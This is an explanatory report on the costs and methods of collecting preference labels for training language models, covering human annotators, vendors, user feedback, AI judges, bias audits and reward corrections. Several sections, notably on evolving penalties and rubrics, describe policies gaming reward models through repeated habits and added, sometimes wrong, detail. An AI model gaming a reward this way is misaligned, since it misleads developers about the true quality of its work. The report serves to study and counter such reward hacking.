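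Comparing texts takes longer. In the last batch for Llama 2, the average response had 259 tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Two such responses contain around 390 words, which take about 1.6 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The annotator must also choose between them and, in Meta's procedure, write the prompt. Four minutes is therefore a plausible allowance for an ordinary chat comparison if the annotator has already read the earlier conversation.

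The time a comparison takes can also depend on how fast the model responds. Anthropic's workers reported that conversations took longer when the system generated several candidates and selected the best, and Anthropic raised their pay. So a developer who uses a slow model to produce the pairs may spend more on annotators as well as on compute. Comparisons also tend to take longer as policies improve and their outputs become harder to tell apart.

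Current hourly rates are harder to establish. Lambert gives the approximate value of a contract but no hourly rate or price per label. The rates below are illustrative assumptions that a vendor's quote should replace.

| Labeler | Hourly rate | Minutes per comparison | Annotators per pair | Share kept | Price per usable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | $30 | 4 | 1 | 80% | $2.50 |
| General | $30 | 4 | 3 | 80% | $7.50 |
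| Expert | $120 | 30 | 1 | 80% | $75 |
| Expert | $120 | 30 | 3 | 80% | $225 |

The expert's hourly rate is four times the general annotator's, but an expert label costs 30 times as much because it also takes longer. At $2.50 per label, one of Anthropic's weekly refreshes of 4,400 labels would cost about $11,000, and Meta's last batch would cost about $620,000. With one expert per pair, the 4,400 labels would cost $330,000. A developer who plans to use experts should therefore measure the time per comparison in a pilot before negotiating the rate.

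How many people should judge each pair? Suppose annotators err independently, and each picks the better response with probability p. Errors shrink the measurable difference between responses by a factor of 2p − 1, so the number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}$$

If each annotator is right 75% of the time (p = 0.75), the majority of three is right 84% of the time. By this formula, a majority label is worth about 1.9 single labels but costs as much as three. Keeping only the pairs on which all three annotators agree raises accuracy to 96% but discards more than half the pairs, so each remaining label is worth about 3.4 single labels and costs as much as nearly seven. For training, it is usually cheaper to label more pairs with one annotator each. For a test set, three judgments per pair may still be worth buying. The calculation assumes that errors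 are random, so extra annotators would not help in either case if they shared a bias, such as a preference for excessive detail.

Anthropic similarly did not filter workers by their agreement with its researchers, hoping that a larger and more diverse set of labels would give as good a return as a smaller, carefully checked one. The workers and researchers later turned out to agree only about 63% of the time. Spending more on quality control can't remove all disagreement, because even careful people disagree. In the OpenAI study, two of the researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices.

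The share of labels kept, s, depends on the length of the program. The OpenAI team counted only the labels it used, and noted that discarded work and test questions could easily cost more than those labels in a short run but added only a modest amount in long ones. For a short program, s could therefore be below 50%. Anthropic also left out comparisons where workers expressed only the weakest preference. If such near-ties become more common as the policy improves, the same rule will discard more paid work.

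Some labels pass every check but are still of little use. When collecting its safety data, Anthropic asked workers to choose the more harmful of two responses. The reward model learned what to avoid from these labels, but after the first exchange they contained little about what a good answer to a harmful request looks like. Anthropic recommended that others let workers choose the better response instead. A small pilot that includes policy training can reveal this kind of mistake before the developer orders the full batch.

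### Vendor contracts and unused labels

A developer can recruit labelers directly, as Anthropic did through the labor platforms MTurk and Upwork. At one stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of its data. Upwork made it easier to pay by the hour and encourage careful conversations, while MTurk workers produced data much faster. OpenAI screened and hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

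A group of 20 people can support a modest refresh schedule. At four minutes each, 4,400 comparisons take 293 hours, which the group could finish in a week by working about 15 hours each. At the same speed, Meta's last batch would take more than 16,600 hours, a week's work for over 400 full-time annotators. Few developers could recruit and manage that many people themselves, so large programs usually depend on vendors.

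Lambert estimates that a small contract with six weekly deliveries costs about $500,000. At the illustrative prices above, that would buy 200,000 general labels or fewer than 7,000 expert ones. The buyer and the vendor first agree on detailed instructions. In the first weeks they correct misunderstandings about the task, and the buyer discards more of the data than it does later. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model.

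The early waste makes short contracts more expensive per usable label. Suppose each comparison costs $2.00, and the developer keeps half of the first two weekly batches and 90% of the rest. A usable label then costs $4.00 in the first two weeks and $2.61 on average over six weeks. If the same annotators continue for another six weeks at 90%, the average falls to $2.40. This favors keeping a trained group between refreshes, provided the developer has enough work for it. Vendors often discount the first batches to attract customers, which may offset part of the loss.

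A larger source of waste is a training pipeline that isn't ready. Suppose the developer expects to refresh the policy every week, but the first update fails and takes five weeks to repair. Meanwhile, the vendor keeps delivering comparisons of the old policy's stories. The developer has paid for six refreshes' worth of labels, all on a single policy. Lambert reports that teams new to the process can end up collecting labels on models they have little confidence in. They also can't correct the vendor, since they have no training results to show which labels are useful.

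Lambert warns that data a team can't readily use often becomes stale and goes to waste. Stale labels can still be added to the training data, but they don't replace the next refresh.

A buyer may not be able to postpone deliveries, because vendors book their workers well in advance. Vendors also favor big budgets and well-known customers, so a new buyer may have to wait. Lambert reports that some vendors have delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Default contract terms often forbid the buyer from publishing what it makes with the data, which matters to a developer planning an open release.

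The safest approach is to complete one small refresh, including the policy update, with labels from the developer's own staff before signing a contract. Even experienced buyers should expect some of the labels they buy to go unused. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of purchased preference data probably never reaches a final model, and he treats this as a normal cost of the work. His estimate is informal, but it is a reason to budget for unused labels separately from those that fail quality control.

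### Labels from product users

A developer can collect preferences from users of a deployed product without paying people to label. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert gives the example of ChatGPT showing a user two responses and asking which is better. Other products collect a thumbs up or down on a single response, and image generators record which of several pictures the user selects. A thumbs up or down doesn't compare two responses, so the developer must either use a training method designed for single judgments or convert the ratings into pairs.

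Users have an advantage over hired annotators because they bring the requests the product receives and respond to the current policy. Lambert notes that it is an open question whether labels from paid workers carry over to the model's eventual users. User feedback also arrives continuously, so the developer doesn't have to book a workforce weeks ahead.

A product can collect many labels even when few users respond. Suppose a story-writing product handles one million conversations a day, shows two responses in 1% of them, and gets a choice from one in ten of the users who see both. It would collect 1,000 comparisons a day, or 20,000 in 20 days. To do this, it would have to generate 10,000 additional responses a day and inconvenience some users by giving them two stories to read.

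These labels may be much noisier than paid ones. As an illustration, if users pick the better story 60% of the time and paid annotators 75%, then by the formula above it takes about six user choices to match one paid label. The 20,000 choices would then be worth about 3,200 paid labels, or $8,000 at $2.50 each. A developer can estimate the actual percentages by having careful annotators judge a sample of the same pairs.

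With enough users, random errors average out, but collecting more biased labels only teaches the reward model the bias more reliably. People who answer a request for feedback may have different tastes from those who ignore it. Users may also reward length, attractive formatting or agreement with their own opinions. Lambert asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since that person may favor flattery. A vendor can assign the two jobs to different people, but with product feedback the same person nearly always does both.

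Users' choices are also a weak guide to factual accuracy. Anthropic told its paid workers to reward honest answers, but even they often preferred responses containing broken web links. Users in a hurry are unlikely to check more carefully. Their choices are more useful for qualities they can judge as they read, such as whether a story is enjoyable, than for the accuracy of medical or legal advice.

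A developer can limit the risk by paying annotators for about 1,000 labels on pairs that users have already judged, spread across the main kinds of request. If annotators and users usually agree on stories, but users consistently choose the more flattering answer to requests for advice, the developer can train on the user labels for stories and keep paying annotators for advice.

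## Using AI feedback in place of human labels

At the illustrative prices above, 4,400 human labels cost about $11,000 from general annotators and $330,000 from experts. A language model can judge the same pairs for just over $100, without a vendor contract. The real saving depends on whether the model's mistakes are random or consistently favor one kind of story.

### How a language model labels a pair

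*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that needs no special training of the judge, the language model that does the labeling. The developer writes a prompt containing instructions on what makes a response good, sometimes a few worked examples, the user's request, the two responses, and a closing line such as "Preferred Response=". The developer then takes the probabilities the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescales them to add up to one, which gives a label such as 0.7 that contains more information than a bare choice.

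The order of the responses affects the judge's answer, so the developer runs each pair through the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and averages the results. If the judge gives story A a 0.7 probability of being better when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label is 0.6. The largest model that Lee and colleagues tested, from Google's PaLM 2 family, chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. Averaging pulls the labels for these pairs toward 0.5, so the developer pays for two calls and gets little information about which response is better.

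The reward model can train directly on the averaged probability p. With Δ = r(x,A) − r(x,B), the loss for one pair is

$$-\,p\,\log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

For p = 0.6, this loss is lowest when the two scores differ by about 0.4. A confident label pushes the scores further apart.

Small changes to the procedure affect how often the judge agrees with people. On summaries, agreement rose from 76.1% to 78.0% when the prompt gave detailed criteria and asked for an explanation before the choice. Human annotators agreed with one another 73 to 77% of the time on the same data. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed prompt reduced agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Averaging over 16 sampled explanations also reduced it, to between 72.8 and 76.2%, and required 16 times as many calls. Using a larger judge had a much bigger benefit, with agreement rising from 62.7% to 73.8%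 to 78.0% across the three sizes of PaLM 2. For these models, a stronger judge was a better use of money than repeated judgments, though newer models may behave differently.

In a refresh, an AI judge replaces the human annotators, and the other steps stay the same. AI feedback makes the short refresh intervals in the DeepMind simulations practical because the labels don't depend on a weekly delivery schedule.

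Lee and colleagues also tried removing the reward model altogether. In this version, the judge rates each rollout from 1 to 10, and the policy trains on the average rating, weighted by the judge's probabilities:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x,y)$$

after rescaling to lie between −1 and 1. No model trains on old outputs, so none goes out of date in the usual way, although the policy can still exploit the judge's errors. On summaries, raters preferred this policy 60% of the time to one trained through a reward model with the same small judge, or 56% after an adjustment for length. The developer then has to run the judge on every rollout, which becomes expensive if the judge reasons at length.

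### The quality of policies trained on AI labels

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one policy on stored human labels and another entirely on AI labels for the same data sets. For summaries, raters preferred the AI-labeled policy to the supervised model 71% of the time, and the human-labeled policy to the same model 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When raters compared the two policies directly, they had no significant preference. In a harmlessness test, raters judged 88% of the AI-labeled policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-labeled policy.

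These results cover a single round of training on tasks that ordinary readers can judge. They also cast some doubt on the accuracy test recommended earlier for deciding when to refresh a reward model. On held-out human labels for summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels was right 74.2% of the time and the one trained on human labels 79.3%, yet the policies trained with them were equally good. When Lee and colleagues compared two prompts for the AI judge, the one that led to a less accurate reward model produced a better policy. A developer choosing between human and AI labels should therefore train a small policy on each and have people compare the outputs.

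AI labels did worse on a wider range of tasks. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo, then an inexpensive OpenAI model, to label responses for a 13-billion-parameter policy at Tencent. Evaluators preferred the trained policy to the model it started from 58% of the time. But the number of responses that met basic standards of honesty, harmlessness and usefulness fell from 151 to 140 out of 240. The policy had learned to write in more detail, and some of the added detail was wrong.

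The team found the source of the problem by checking 500 labels in each main category against human judgments. The last column shows the accuracy after a change to the procedure for multiple-choice and math problems.

| Category | Basic AI labels | AI labels with answer checking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Math | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Open questions | 78.1% | unchanged |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries | 56.6% | unchanged |

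On multiple-choice questions, the basic labels were no better than chance. The improved procedure first checks each response's final answer against a known correct answer and ranks every correct response above every wrong one. The judge then compares the reasoning in the correct responses. Pairs of wrong responses get no label, because the judge couldn't rank them reliably.

With these labels, 156 of 240 responses met the basic standards, five more than at the start, and evaluators preferred the policy to its starting point 57% of the time. The gain of five responses could be chance, but standard benchmarks also favored answer checking. After 360 training steps, the average score on four tests of knowledge, coding and math had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 with basic labels and was still 47.3 with answer checking. Answer checking needs reference answers, so it can't help with stories.

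AI labels may also add little to human labels that a developer already has. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on both AI and human labels, the resulting policy beat the supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that was not significant.

### The price of an AI label

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure is the price of two GPT-4 calls, each with 830 input tokens at $0.03 per thousand and 61 output tokens at $0.06 per thousand. The study's labels came from PaLM 2, so this figure is an estimate of what a buyer would pay to use another provider's model. The human figure is the number of words in an average example, 304, multiplied by the per-word rate of Google Cloud's labeling service. The estimates exclude the costs of training annotators, paying experts'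 higher rates, and setting up the AI judge.

Li and colleagues report a much larger gap. AI labeling with answer checking cost ¥0.35 for a prompt with nine responses, while human labeling with three annotators cost ¥6.3 per pair of responses. Nine responses form 36 pairs, so human labels for one prompt would cost ¥227. They put this cost at about ¥150, which doesn't match their own price per pair. By either figure, the AI labels were more than 400 times cheaper, but they were less accurate than the labels in the Google study.

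For a new estimate, a developer can use the formula

$$\text{price per AI label} = 2\,(n_{in}\,c_{in} + n_{out}\,c_{out})$$

where n is the number of tokens per call, c is the price per token, and the factor of two pays for reversing the order. Suppose a model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, an illustrative price that the provider's current list should replace. The 2023 summarization example would then cost about half a cent, less than a tenth of the original estimate. A pair of 1,000-token stories with 500 tokens of instructions would cost three cents if the judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and two of the three cents would pay for the reasoning. At that price, 4,400 labels cost $132.

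If an AI judge's errors are random, its labels can be cheaper than human labels of the same value, even when the judge is inaccurate. By the formula used above for annotators, a label that is right 58.6% of the time, the overall accuracy of the basic labels at Tencent, is worth about an eighth of one that is right 75% of the time. Eight such labels from the judge would cost $0.24, compared with $2.50 for one human label. Human labels are therefore preferable mainly because the judge's errors may not be random, and rarely because of price.

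### Sending difficult pairs to people

A developer can let the judge label most pairs and pay people only for the ones it probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a Microsoft study, find these pairs with the reward model itself:

1. A general-purpose language model labels every pair.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels and computes, for each training pair, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one.
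3. The developer ranks the pairs by this difference. A large positive difference means that the label fits the pattern in the other labels. A negative difference means that the reward model scores the rejected response higher, even after training on the label.
4. The procedure automatically reverses the labels at the very bottom of the ranking, where the conflict is strongest. People label the pairs just above these.
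5. The next training set combines the human labels, each repeated four times, with AI labels from the upper part of the ranking. It leaves out many pairs in the middle, where the AI labels are less reliable.
6. The developer retrains the reward model and repeats the process, sending a new batch of pairs to people each time.

Xu and colleagues ran this procedure on a random quarter of each data set and used the final reward model to label the rest. Humans labeled 6% of the 161,000 pairs in the dialogue data set and 7% of the 93,000 in the summarization set. The reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on dialogue and from 78.8% to 88.0% on summaries.

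They then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on each set of labels and had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare it with the supervised model. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained policy won.

| Labels used for training | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, plus human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
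| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Selecting the pairs clearly mattered, but so did the repetition and the omission of unreliable AI labels. In a dialogue test with a weaker judge, the full procedure reached 87.7% accuracy after five rounds. Accuracy stayed at about 76% when the developers added the same number of human labels but skipped the repetition and kept the unreliable AI labels.

The 6 to 7% figure is probably too low for a real program, because the study collected no new human labels. Xu and colleagues took existing ones from public data sets and corrected them first. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with its scores, which changed 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. The resulting labels were exceptionally consistent, but producing them required the full set of human labels that the method is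 supposed to make unnecessary. Real annotators would make the most mistakes on the difficult pairs, which are the ones the procedure sends them, and the procedure would then repeat each mistake four times.

A simpler approach is to divide the work by type of request. Given the accuracies measured at Tencent, a developer could use the AI judge for open questions, use answer checking for math, and pay people to label reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries. If those three categories made up 40% of a 4,400-label refresh, the cost of human labels would fall from $11,000 to $4,400. This approach requires only a few hundred human checks per category, but it can't separate easy summaries from hard ones.

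A third use of a small human-labeling budget is to train a specialized judge. In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (2024), the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and an active selection rule picks a small subset for an expert to rate. The developer fine-tunes a language model on these ratings and uses it to rate the remaining responses.

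The expert rates the current policy's own responses, so the judge fits the outputs the policy currently produces. But the judge is also learned, so it can go out of date just like a reward model. The study covers only one iteration, so it doesn't show how often the expert would have to supply new ratings. A systematic error in the expert's 1,000 ratings would also spread to the other 9,000.

### When to buy the expensive rating

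Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive how to divide a budget between cheap and expensive ratings. Their aim is to estimate an average, such as how often people prefer a new policy to the old one. A judge rates every pair, and people rate a random share p of them. The estimate is the judge's average plus a correction based on the pairs that have both ratings, so it remains unbiased even if the judge is not. The best share is

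$$p = \sqrt{\frac{c_{AI}}{c_{human}} \cdot \frac{e}{v - e}}$$

where c is the price of a rating, v is the variance of the human ratings, and e is the average squared difference between the AI and human ratings. If e exceeds v · c_human/(c_human + c_AI), the AI ratings don't help, and the developer should have people rate everything.

Suppose people are evenly split between the two policies, so v = 0.25. The judge agrees with them 78% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.78 in each choice, so e = 0.172. At $0.03 per judge rating and $2.50 per human rating, p is 0.16. A budget of $1,000 then covers about 2,300 pairs, of which people rate about 370. Getting the same precision from human ratings alone would cost about $1,260.

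If the judge reported only its choice, e would rise to 0.22, and $1,000 would achieve only as much as $1,050 spent on human ratings alone, which is a good reason to record probabilities. The judge's inaccuracy limits how much a lower price for AI ratings would help. Even if they were free, $1,000 spent on human ratings would achieve only as much as about $1,460 spent on human ratings alone.

The developer can save more by asking people about the pairs on which the judge is most likely to be wrong. Under the optimal rule, the chance of buying a human rating is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error on that pair, capped at one. In a test on Chatbot Arena, a public collection of comparisons between chat models, this rule reached a given precision with about 40% of the usual budget, but the "expensive" ratings came from another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, instead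 of people. In a test with human ratings of question answering, combining human and judge ratings still helped, but choosing the pairs this way was only slightly better than choosing them at random.

Angelopoulos and colleagues derived the rule for evaluation, so it applies directly to the human win rates that developers use to decide when a refresh is due. They extended the theory to some simpler model-fitting problems, but not to training a large reward model, so the rule is at best a rough guide to buying training labels.

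### Errors that more labels do not remove

The most serious objection to AI feedback is that a judge can repeatedly make the same mistake on a certain kind of pair. Suppose one story in each pair is much more detailed than the other, and people choose the detailed story half the time. Judge A contradicts them in 20% of cases, whichever story they chose. Judge B contradicts them in 5% of cases when they chose the detailed story and 35% when they chose the plainer one. Both judges agree with people 80% of the time, but Judge B picks the detailed story in 65% of pairs instead of half. With more labels, a developer could estimate that share more precisely, but it would stay near 65%. Using Judge B to refresh the reward model in our running example would therefore reinforce the fault the refresh was meant to fix.

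Selecting pairs by their reward difference doesn't correct a judge's consistent bias. If the judge favors detail, the reward model learns the same preference, and the mislabeled pairs rise to the top of the ranking, where Xu and colleagues treat the labels as most reliable. They have people check a sample of these pairs, but that sample is less than 0.1% of the data. A second judge may not help if it has learned the same preference from similar training data.

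A small set of human labels can reveal such errors. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use one to measure a judge's two error rates separately. Their purpose is to certify that a model fails less often than some limit, but the same arithmetic works for preferences. Let t be how often the judge picks the detailed story when people do, and f how often it picks the detailed story when people don't. If people choose the detailed story in a share q of pairs, the judge will choose it in a share

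$$q_J = f + (t - f)\,q$$

For Judge B, t = 0.95, f = 0.35 and q_J = 0.65. Solving for q gives (0.65 − 0.35)/(0.95 − 0.35) = 0.5, the correct share.

This corrects the average but doesn't show which labels are wrong, so the reward model would still train on biased data. The correction also adds uncertainty, because the developer has to estimate t and f. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the corrected estimate is better than one from the human labels alone. If the share is near one half and the judge's errors are equally common in both directions, the judge has to agree with people more than about 85% of the time. They found that prediction-powered inference, the family of methods that the mixing rule above comes from, usually did better than their own correction, especially with poor judges.

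For a refresh, the more important use of an audit set is to detect a one-sided error before training on the labels. People label pairs of stories from the current policy that differ in some suspect feature, such as detail. The developer then splits the pairs by whether people chose the more or the less detailed story, and compares the judge's error rate in the two groups. The table gives the audit size needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, if the average error rate is about 20%.

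| Difference in error rates | Pairs per group | Total | Cost at $2.50 | Cost at $75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 60 | 120 | $300 | $9,000 |
| 10 points | 250 | 500 | $1,250 | $37,500 |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 2,000 | $5,000 | $150,000 |

An audit of 500 pairs is a reasonable default. It would easily detect the 30-point difference between Judge B's error rates. The table assumes that the human labels are correct. If annotators make random mistakes 25% of the time, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 700 pairs, which is still cheaper than having three annotators label each of 500 pairs.

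For a refresh with 4,400 AI labels, the 500-pair audit would cost almost ten times as much as the labels it checks. The audit and the AI labels together would cost about $1,400, compared with $11,000 for human labels alone. The developer can also check for other biases, such as a preference for length or flattery, by regrouping the same audit pairs, as long as each group is large enough. Testing 20 features at the 5% level will produce about one false alarm on average, so the developer should confirm any finding on new pairs.

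Feng and colleagues warn against using the same data to choose a judge and later certify it. For the same reason, a developer should adjust the judge's prompt on one set of human labels and audit it on another. Each refresh also needs new audit pairs, since a judge that was accurate on last month's stories may be wrong about this month's. If the audit shows a one-sided error, the developer can rewrite the judge's rubric or pay people to label the affected pairs.

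An audit finds only the errors that someone thought to test for and that the annotators can recognize. If the annotators skim and, like the judge, reward detail, the audit will miss the judge's bias. Lee and colleagues recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment. Audits will also become less informative as policies approach the strength of their judges and produce work that people struggle to assess.

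## Correcting the reward with few or no new preference labels

A developer who can't afford or can't wait for a new batch of labels can retrain the reward model on old labels or change how the reward is computed from one training step to the next. Both options require compute but add no human judgments, so the result depends on how much useful information the old labels, or another language model, already contain.

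### Reweighting old comparisons

Suppose the current policy writes more detailed stories than the starting policy did. A few of the comparisons people labeled at the start were between unusually detailed stories, and those are now more relevant than comparisons between plain stories. Ackermann and colleagues give them more weight when retraining the reward model, a technique called importance weighting.

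Training needs the average loss ℓ on pairs that the current policy πⁱ would write, but people labeled pairs from the starting policy π¹. Multiplying and dividing by the probability of each pair under π¹ turns one average into the other:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^i}[\ell] = \sum P_{\pi^i}\,\ell = \sum P_{\pi^1}\,\frac{P_{\pi^i}}{P_{\pi^1}}\,\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^1}[w\,\ell]$$

The probability of a labeled pair is the probability of the prompt, times that of each response, times the chance that a rater prefers the first response to the second. The prompt and the rater don't depend on the policy, so those factors cancel, which leaves

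$$w = \frac{\pi^i(y_w \mid x)\;\pi^i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w \mid x)\;\pi^1(y_l \mid x)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as before to write one story in a pair and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of six. A pair of plain stories, each half as likely as before, gets a weight of one quarter. With unlimited labels, this method reaches θ*, the best fit for the current policy.

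In principle the weights change with every policy update, but Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model only after every 100,000 training samples. Each time, they also make the current policy the reference for the KL penalty, because the new reward model should be accurate there. The table shows how often the trained policy's response beat a reference response, according to a gold reward model.

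| Task | Policy | Standard training | Reweighting, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat | Pythia, 1 billion | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row is an average of several runs. The gains were much smaller in chat than in summarization. With GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, in place of the gold reward model for both labeling and evaluation, the method raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%. It needed no new labels and lengthened the run by 19%, from 549 to 653 minutes on eight GPUs.

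The weights probably contributed little to these gains. Raw weights vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues dampened them by dividing by a blend of the two policies' probabilities, which caps a weight at 10, and then raising the result to the power 0.001, which turns 10 into 1.002. Even a pair that the current policy is e⁵⁰ times less likely to write has a weight of 0.95. The new reward model therefore trained on the old labels in almost their original proportions.

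An ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter, supports this reading. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate on summaries from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two, so moving the reference alone gave 88% of the gain from the one-retraining version and 65% of the gain from the two-retraining version. These were single runs, and the ablation did not include retraining with all weights equal to one, which would have isolated the effect of the weights. A developer could reasonably try moving the KL reference first, since it doesn't require retraining the reward model. But this also lets the policy move further from the stories people labeled, so an independent check of quality becomes more important.

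### Why full weights fail far from the labels

Using the weights at full strength would leave too little data. A common measure of what remains is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². With n labeled pairs and an average weight of one, this is roughly n divided by the average of w². If the policy has moved K nats from its starting point, each pair contains two responses and so differs by 2K nats, and the average of w² is at least e²ᴷ. Hence

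$$n_{\text{eff}} \;\lesssim\; n\,e^{-2K}$$

The experiments used about 278,000 pairs. These would be worth at most about 5,100 pairs from the current policy at a divergence of 2 nats, about 13 at 5 nats, and less than one at 10 nats. Reinforcement learning often moves a policy further than 10 nats.

The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues derive shows the same problem. It grows in proportion to the largest weight W and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so if W grows tenfold, keeping the same guarantee takes a hundred times as many labels. If nobody has labeled a story without a plot, there is no comparison to give more weight to, even though the formula for w still formally applies because a language model gives every possible text some probability.

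The method also requires the probability of each labeled response under the policy that wrote it. A developer can record this with almost no extra work when sampling the response, or calculate it later from a saved copy of the policy. Neither is possible for stories written by people or for public comparison data from unknown models. The requirement therefore excludes much of the data that programs such as Llama 2 used to start their reward models.

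### Penalties written during training

Another approach leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts points for response patterns it seems to overrate. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynalize, which uses two language models to do this.

Every five training steps, a large model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses along with their scores. It also receives a note of which ones scored above average for their prompt, since training is making those more likely. It can propose one new penalty at a time, and the habit has to appear in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every response against all active penalties in a single pass. The reward becomes

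$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j} h_j(x,y)$$

where h_j is 1 if penalty j applies and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. The large model works in the background, so training continues under the existing penalties until a new one is ready. A penalty expires when none of the sampled responses trigger it.

This division of labor leaves little work for the large, more expensive model. In a run of 200 steps with 512 responses each, the smaller model performs 102,400 checks, while the large one processes about 1,300 responses.

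Baldo and colleagues tested the method on a 35-billion-parameter policy in two tasks, writing a counselor's replies and short stories. The reward models learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists and of readers. Language models scored quality on separate benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Reward model only, best | Reward model only, final | With penalties, best | With penalties, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
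| Counseling (MindEval) | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench Creative Writing) | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Late in the story runs, the reward model's own score averaged 12.19 without penalties and 10.93 with them, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the worse policy.

Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of story training, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither habit is a serious fault in a single response. A rater comparing two stories can't know that the next thousand will also be set in space, and a reward model that scores one story at a time can't detect the repetition either. The best argument for the method is that a model that reads many responses together can detect it. Ordinary preference labels lack this information,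 so more of them might not have fixed the problem.

Penalties have to be added early, while some responses still lack the habit. The training algorithm compares each response with the average for its group of 16 responses to the same prompt. If m of the 16 incur a penalty of λ, each of those loses λ(1 − m/16) relative to the average, and each of the others gains λm/16. When all 16 have the habit, the penalty changes nothing. The policy could then learn an alternative only if a higher sampling temperature, an earlier checkpoint or some other source of variety produced one.

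The team tested whether the list of penalties could be used to repair the reward model permanently. They built about 15,000 new training pairs from the run. In each pair, the preferred response triggered no penalties and had a high score from the old reward model, while the rejected one triggered at least one penalty. Adding these pairs to the original 30,000 or so examples raised the reward model's accuracy only from 78.5% to 78.6%. The new policy soon exploited the retrained model too, mostly through different habits.

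Baldo and colleagues conclude that correcting known biases isn't enough and the search for new ones has to continue during training. The experiment supports this for pairs built by models. It doesn't test a refresh with human labels, because no person judged any of the 15,000 pairs. The study also has no ablations of the method, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the strength of the large model, the value of λ or the frequency of proposals.

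### Revising the scoring rules as a whole

For open-ended tasks, many developers now skip the learned reward model and have a judge score each response against a rubric. A fixed rubric goes out of date much as a learned reward model does, because the policy finds habits that the rubric rewards. It can also stop distinguishing between responses, and the policy learns nothing from a group of responses with equal scores. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a checklist to score writing from before and after 120 steps of training. The share of prompts on which every response got the same score rose from 19% to 53%.

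Earlier methods with evolving rubrics change the criteria. RLER adds criteria based on the current policy's responses, and OpenRS writes new criteria for each pair it compares. EvoRS can also change how it turns the criteria into a score, which matters because scoring rules differ in the faults they catch. On a small set of responses with invented statistics and authorities, a checklist gave an average score of 0.96, a continuous rating gave 0.71, and a rule that deducts points for flaws gave 0.42.

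EvoRS represents the reward as a small program. Each part scores the response on some criteria, and further operations combine the scores. Every five training steps, an agent running on GPT-5.4 revises the program:

1. The agent reads recent responses and the scores from each part of the program, and looks for a failure. If it finds none, the program stays as it is.
2. It drafts several limited changes, such as rewording a criterion, adding a deduction for a particular flaw or changing a weight.
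3. The current program and each revised version score the same recent responses (48 of them in one example).
4. The version that best repairs the failure without disturbing good cases becomes the new reward. If no version is an improvement, the old program continues.

The agent never scores responses for training. A 27-billion-parameter model does that by following the current program, so the rules remain constant between revisions.

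The table shows benchmark scores for a 4-billion-parameter policy, averaged over three language-model judges. The last five rows are ablations.

| Reward used in training | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| One fixed rubric per task | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| One fixed rubric per prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| RLER | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| OpenRS | 56.4 | 58.6 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |
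| EvoRS, changing only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 |
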